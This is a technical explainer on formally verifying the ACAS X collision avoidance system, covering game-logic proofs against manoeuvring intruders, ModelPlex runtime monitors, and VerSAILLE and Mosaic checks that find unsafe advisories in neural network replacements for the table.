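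No one seems to have later published a proof for the interpolated ACAS X table. Kouskoulas and colleagues confirm that a full verification would need guarantees for points off the grid, but they had stopped pursuing full verification. Some of the counterexamples at the grid points were not going to be fixed, so the claim that the whole table is safe was already false. The researchers instead worked on proving safety or danger in particular situations.

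Later researchers have solved related problems. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues dealt with a neural network that replaces the table. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), Boniol, Brunel and colleagues checked the tables of ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, which advises left and right turns. They converted five tables, each with nearly 90 million states, into exact diagrams of yes-or-no decisions, which let them test a property for every state at once.

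In the system that Boniol and colleagues describe, however, the computer rounds each situation to the nearest grid point and reads the advisory stored there, without averaging. Checking every stored state therefore covers every advisory that those tables can give.

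## Later work: manoeuvring intruders, runtime checks and neural networks

After the 2017 paper, Mitsch and two co-authors proved results for intruders that do not fly in a straight line. In a separate project, he and others studied neural networks that replace the table. They used a method that he and Platzer had published in 2014 for checking systems as they run.

### The encounter as a game

A dL formula p → [α]q has to hold for every choice in α, no matter who makes it. If the researchers had simply let the intruder accelerate in the old model, the formula would have been false, because a pilot who does only the minimum cannot always avoid an intruder that climbs too.

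Even a gentle climb by the intruder can remove almost all the vertical separation. Suppose both aircraft are in level flight, with the intruder 4,000 ft ahead, closing at 200 ft/s and 250 ft above the ownship. If the intruder stays level and the ownship's pilot responds to "climb at 1,500 ft/min" as weakly as allowed, the ownship is about 149 ft above the intruder when they come within 500 ft horizontally. But if the intruder accelerates upwards at 1 ft/s², about a thirtieth of g, it climbs 153 ft in that time and the aircraft are almost level.

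Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, treat the two pilots as opposing players. A real intruder does not try to collide, but a confused pilot may still make the worst possible move. The researchers used differential game logic (dGL), which extends dL with an operator that hands a choice to the other player. Lightly simplified, the program for an intruder that can climb and descend is

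```
1   [ ( ( ?true  ∪  (w := −1 ∪ w := 1); u := ∗; ?Safe(w, u) );
2       ( a_o := ∗; ?(−a_max ≤ a_o ≤ a_max) )ᵈ;
3       ( a_i := ∗; ?(−c < a_i < c); { r′ = −r_v, h′ = −v, v′ = a_o − a_i } )∗
4     )∗ ]  ( |r| > r_p  or  |h| > h_p )
```

The raised d in line 2 marks the ownship's choice of acceleration, a_o. The formula now means that the ownship can always choose a_o so that no NMAC occurs, whatever happens in the other lines. The ownship does not control the advisory in line 1, so the result covers every advisory that passes the safety test.

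The pilot has to choose first, and the intruder can then change its acceleration, a_i, any number of times before the pilot can respond. Cleaveland and colleagues gave the intruder this advantage because ACAS X tracks the position and speed of other aircraft but not their acceleration.

For a climb advisory, the winning strategy is

a_o = a_min + c  while v < u

a_o = c  once v ≥ u

As before, v and u are vertical speeds relative to the intruder. The intruder's acceleration stays below c, so the ownship's relative speed increases at more than a_min until it reaches u, and never falls back below u. The ownship therefore stays at or above the least compliant path from 2015 relative to the intruder, and the safe region does not change.

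The strategy requires an ownship that can accelerate at a_min + c. If c is g/4, this is g/2, twice the minimum the designers assume for a first advisory. Cleaveland and colleagues point out that a requirement of this kind is unavoidable, since no strategy can guarantee escape from an intruder that is strictly more manoeuvrable.

In the example above, with c at 1 ft/s², the strategy restores the gap of about 149 ft, but by then the ownship is climbing at 42.5 ft/s (2,550 ft/min). The advisory required only 1,500 ft/min, and a pilot who does no more than that is not safe.

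The earlier theorems guaranteed that every path that complied with the advisory within the model's limits was safe, whereas the new result guarantees only that the pilot in the game has at least one safe way to fly. It assumes less about the intruder but more about the pilot, who has to watch the relative vertical speed and compensate. These models also assume that the pilot reacts immediately.

A different model lets the intruder change the closing speed r_v, by turning or accelerating, to any value between zero and a fixed maximum. The region must then be safe for every closing speed in that range. Checking constant speeds is enough, because the intruder could cover the same distance in the same time at some constant speed within the range. The intruder cannot turn back, and the ownship still does not turn.

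The fullest model combines vertical manoeuvres with the safeable condition. Cleaveland and colleagues conclude that a suitable follow-up advisory always exists, which the 2017 paper had left unproved. However, their condition does not limit the vertical speed of that follow-up, while the strongest real advisories stop at 2,500 ft/min. None of the seven models allows the intruder to manoeuvre both vertically and horizontally, and extending the safeable condition to horizontal manoeuvres remained future work.

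The simplest proof, for an intruder that flies straight, took 163 tactic steps (commands in the proof script), and KeYmaera X checked it in 18 seconds. Adding vertical manoeuvres raised this only to 196 steps and 35 seconds. The fullest model needed 2,782 steps and 1,404 seconds. The safeable model with a straight-flying intruder is simpler, but it needed 3,402 steps and 1,786 seconds because the researchers proved it first and learned from it how to organize the harder case.

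Cleaveland and colleagues did not test any ACAS X table against these conditions. For vertical manoeuvres without later advisories, a new comparison would be of limited use because the safe region is the same as in 2015, so the same grid points would fail. A pass at any other grid point would now also mean that a sufficiently capable and attentive pilot could escape a manoeuvring intruder.

### Checking decisions while the system runs

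A theorem about a model applies to a real flight only if the flight fits the model. Mitsch and Platzer (2014) developed ModelPlex to check this during operation. It turns a proved dL model into a monitor, a formula that compares the system's latest measurements and decisions with what the model allows.

The derivation starts from a proved formula p → [α∗]q. ModelPlex removes the loop, leaving one round of α, and replaces "after every run" with "after at least one run", written ⟨α⟩. The new formula is true if some run of α leads from the previous values x to the new values x⁺. The theorem prover then simplifies it until no programs or differential equations remain. The resulting arithmetic formula, which depends on the measurements, is the monitor. Mitsch explained in his 2018 talk that the heavy computation happens in advance, in the proof.

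Mitsch and Platzer illustrate this with a water tank that must not overflow. The tank has capacity m and currently holds x. At least once every ε seconds, a controller chooses a flow f, which is negative when water runs out. The main parts of the monitor are

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε  and  x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺

where t⁺ is the time that has passed since the decision. The first part fails if the controller orders an inflow that could overfill the tank before its next decision. The second fails if the level does not change as predicted, for example because the tank leaks.

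A controller monitor checks only the controller's decision, before it takes effect. A model monitor also checks whether the last measured change fits the model's physics. The system may already be unsafe by the time this monitor detects a mismatch, so a prediction monitor checks in advance whether the decision would still be safe if the actual physics deviated from the model by a limited amount. If a check fails, a separately verified fail-safe controller takes over.

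No controller can guarantee safety without that limit, because the world could then deviate arbitrarily between two measurements. Exact models also cause needless alarms, since real sensors are never exact. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add the expected measurement errors to the model before deriving the monitor. They tried the method on earlier models of cars, trains and a ground robot, but not on aircraft.

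For ACAS X, a controller monitor would check whether the intruder is in the safe region of the advisory the system is about to issue. Jeannin and colleagues proposed this in 2015 as one of three ways to build the safe regions into ACAS X itself.

The first proposal is to penalize unsafe advisories during the optimization that produces the table. This would influence the design most directly and let the optimizer account for the restriction when it scores earlier decisions. But someone would have to choose the size of the penalty, and interpolation between grid points could still produce unsafe advice.

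In the second proposal, which follows ModelPlex, ACAS X would check the final advisory in flight and replace it if it is unsafe and a safe one exists. Jeannin and colleagues regard this as the cleanest option in theory, with strong guarantees whenever the encounter fits the model. It would also avoid the interpolation problem, because the check applies to the actual situation. However, it requires an additional decision component.

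The third proposal would use the safe regions to add another score to those ACAS X computes in flight, and unsafe advisories would score worse. This would fit easily into the existing software, but ACAS X could still issue an unsafe advisory, depending on the size of the new score and how it interacts with the scores for ground proximity and coordination.

All three proposals predate the safeable condition. The second would work better with it than with the 2015 condition, because a check based on the older condition would often replace mild advisories that were still safeable.

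In 2015 the researchers were still discussing the proposals with the developers. Seven years later, Cleaveland and colleagues did not mention any of them being adopted, and it remains unclear whether ACAS X included any of the proposals.

### Proving a neural network safe

A runtime check needs a safe fallback, and it does not show in advance how often the controller will fail. Both are drawbacks when the controller is a neural network, which some researchers have proposed as a replacement for the table. Cleaveland and colleagues recount that Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer trained a network to approximate the ACAS X table to save storage and computing time. The networks in a later benchmark for vertical collision avoidance each have six layers of 45 units, or roughly 11,000 stored numbers.

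Such a network computes scores for any combination of altitude, speed and time, so it has no grid points to check one by one. Existing tools can prove that its outputs satisfy a given condition for every input in a range, but this doesn't prove anything about the flight that follows. Other tools analyse the network together with the aircraft's motion, usually over a few seconds, using approximations that make longer predictions less precise.

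In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) handle the motion with a dL proof and the neural network with a network verifier. They call the link between the two VerSAILLE.

#### From the proof to a specification

VerSAILLE starts from a proved dL model and uses ModelPlex to derive a controller monitor. It also uses the loop invariant from the proof, a condition that is true at the start and remains true after every round. The specification for the network is then

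invariant → controller monitor

In other words, whenever the invariant holds, the network's decision has to be one that the proved model allows.

In one of the paper's examples, a car approaches another from behind. Let p be the gap, v the closing speed, B the maximum braking and T the longest time between decisions. The invariant is essentially that p ≥ v²/(2B), so that the car still has room to stop. The network may hold the car's speed only if p − T·v > v²/(2B), so that the car will also have room to stop at the next decision.

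If the car closes at 10 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 10 m to stop. At a distance of 12 m it can still stop, but the network decides only every half second. If it holds the speed until the next decision, only 7 m remain, which is too short to stop. The network has therefore violated the specification before any crash occurs.

For collision avoidance, Teuber and colleagues use Jeannin and colleagues' model and invariant for advisories that the pilot follows indefinitely. The invariant is that the intruder is in the safe region of the current advisory. The network may keep that advisory or switch to another whose safe region also contains the intruder.

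Successful verification establishes safety without a time limit. If the invariant holds and the network meets the specification, the dL proof covers the network's decision and guarantees that the invariant will still hold when the next decision is due. The same reasoning then applies to each later decision. Teuber and colleagues proved in general that the dL formula remains true when a network that meets the specification replaces the controller.

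They compared this with tools that follow the motion directly, using a network for the car example. The only other tool that succeeded took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving, starting from 0.009% of the states. The new method took 124 seconds to prove a retrained network safe for a drive of any length, except when the cars were almost touching.

#### Checking nonlinear conditions

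The specification contains products and squares such as v², but fast network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues developed a second method, Mosaic, to overcome this limitation.

Mosaic first encloses each curve between straight-line bounds. It then divides the inputs into regions that do not overlap and writes one linear question for each, so the verifier does not analyse the same inputs repeatedly. For the collision avoidance networks, Mosaic produced about 19,000 questions, where a simple expansion of the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion.

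An existing verifier, nnenum, resolves these questions and returns every region in which the network may break the rules. Some of these regions are false alarms, caused by the gap between the curve and its straight-line bounds. To remove them, Mosaic uses the fact that the whole network is a single linear function within each returned region, because each unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. Mosaic replaces the network with that function and checks the original nonlinear condition exactly, which is feasible because only a few input variables remain.

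The method reports a network as unsafe only if a real violation of the specification exists, and as safe only if none does. It also covers every input in the range, whereas the 2017 comparison covered only grid points.

#### Results for the collision avoidance networks

The benchmark has a separate network for each previous advisory. Teuber and colleagues checked eight of them against intruders in level flight, with height differences of up to 8,000 ft, ownship vertical speeds of up to 100 ft/s, and 6 to 40 seconds left before a possible NMAC.

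| Previous advisory | Result | Running time | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 hours | none |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 hours | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.45 hours | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.18 hours | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 hours | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 hours | 11,323 |
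| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 hours | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 hours | 7,846 |

The first row means that if "do not climb" was the previous advisory and was safe, whatever advisory the network gives next is safe too. It does not mean that "do not climb" is always safe advice. The exact check was essential for this network because the straight-line bounds alone had produced false counterexamples.

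The running times for the unsafe networks cover the search for every counterexample region. Finding the first counterexample took from about 2.5 minutes to 1 hour 23 minutes. All eight analyses together took about 28 hours on a laptop processor. Like the earlier counts of grid points, the number of regions is a poor measure of danger.

In one counterexample, the network tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 ft/min and then to descend at the same rate, which leads to a near mid-air collision (NMAC) six seconds later. The specification applies only when the previous advisory is still safe, so in every counterexample, including this one, the network could have kept that advisory.

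Some of the counterexamples may be less serious. The specification uses the stricter condition from 2015, so some of the unsafe advisories might be safeable.

The two positive results are also narrow. Teuber and colleagues left out "clear of conflict", so a network that wrongly gives no advice would still pass. When they let the intruder climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples even for the two networks that had passed. The underlying model also assumes that the pilot responds at once.

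These are research networks, not the version of ACAS X designed for installation in aircraft, so their faults are not evidence of faults in that version. A network's bad decision may come from the table it imitates or from errors that training introduced.

Counterexamples can help improve a network. In the car example, about 3% of one network's inputs led to unsafe actions. Teuber and colleagues retrained it with more emphasis on the regions where it had failed. After two rounds, they could prove it safe except at very small distances, where an emergency brake could take over.

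Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) applied the same approach to highway driving in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, which Mitsch did not co-author. They found numerous counterexamples in two neural networks, partly because the simulator used for training did not match the written specification.
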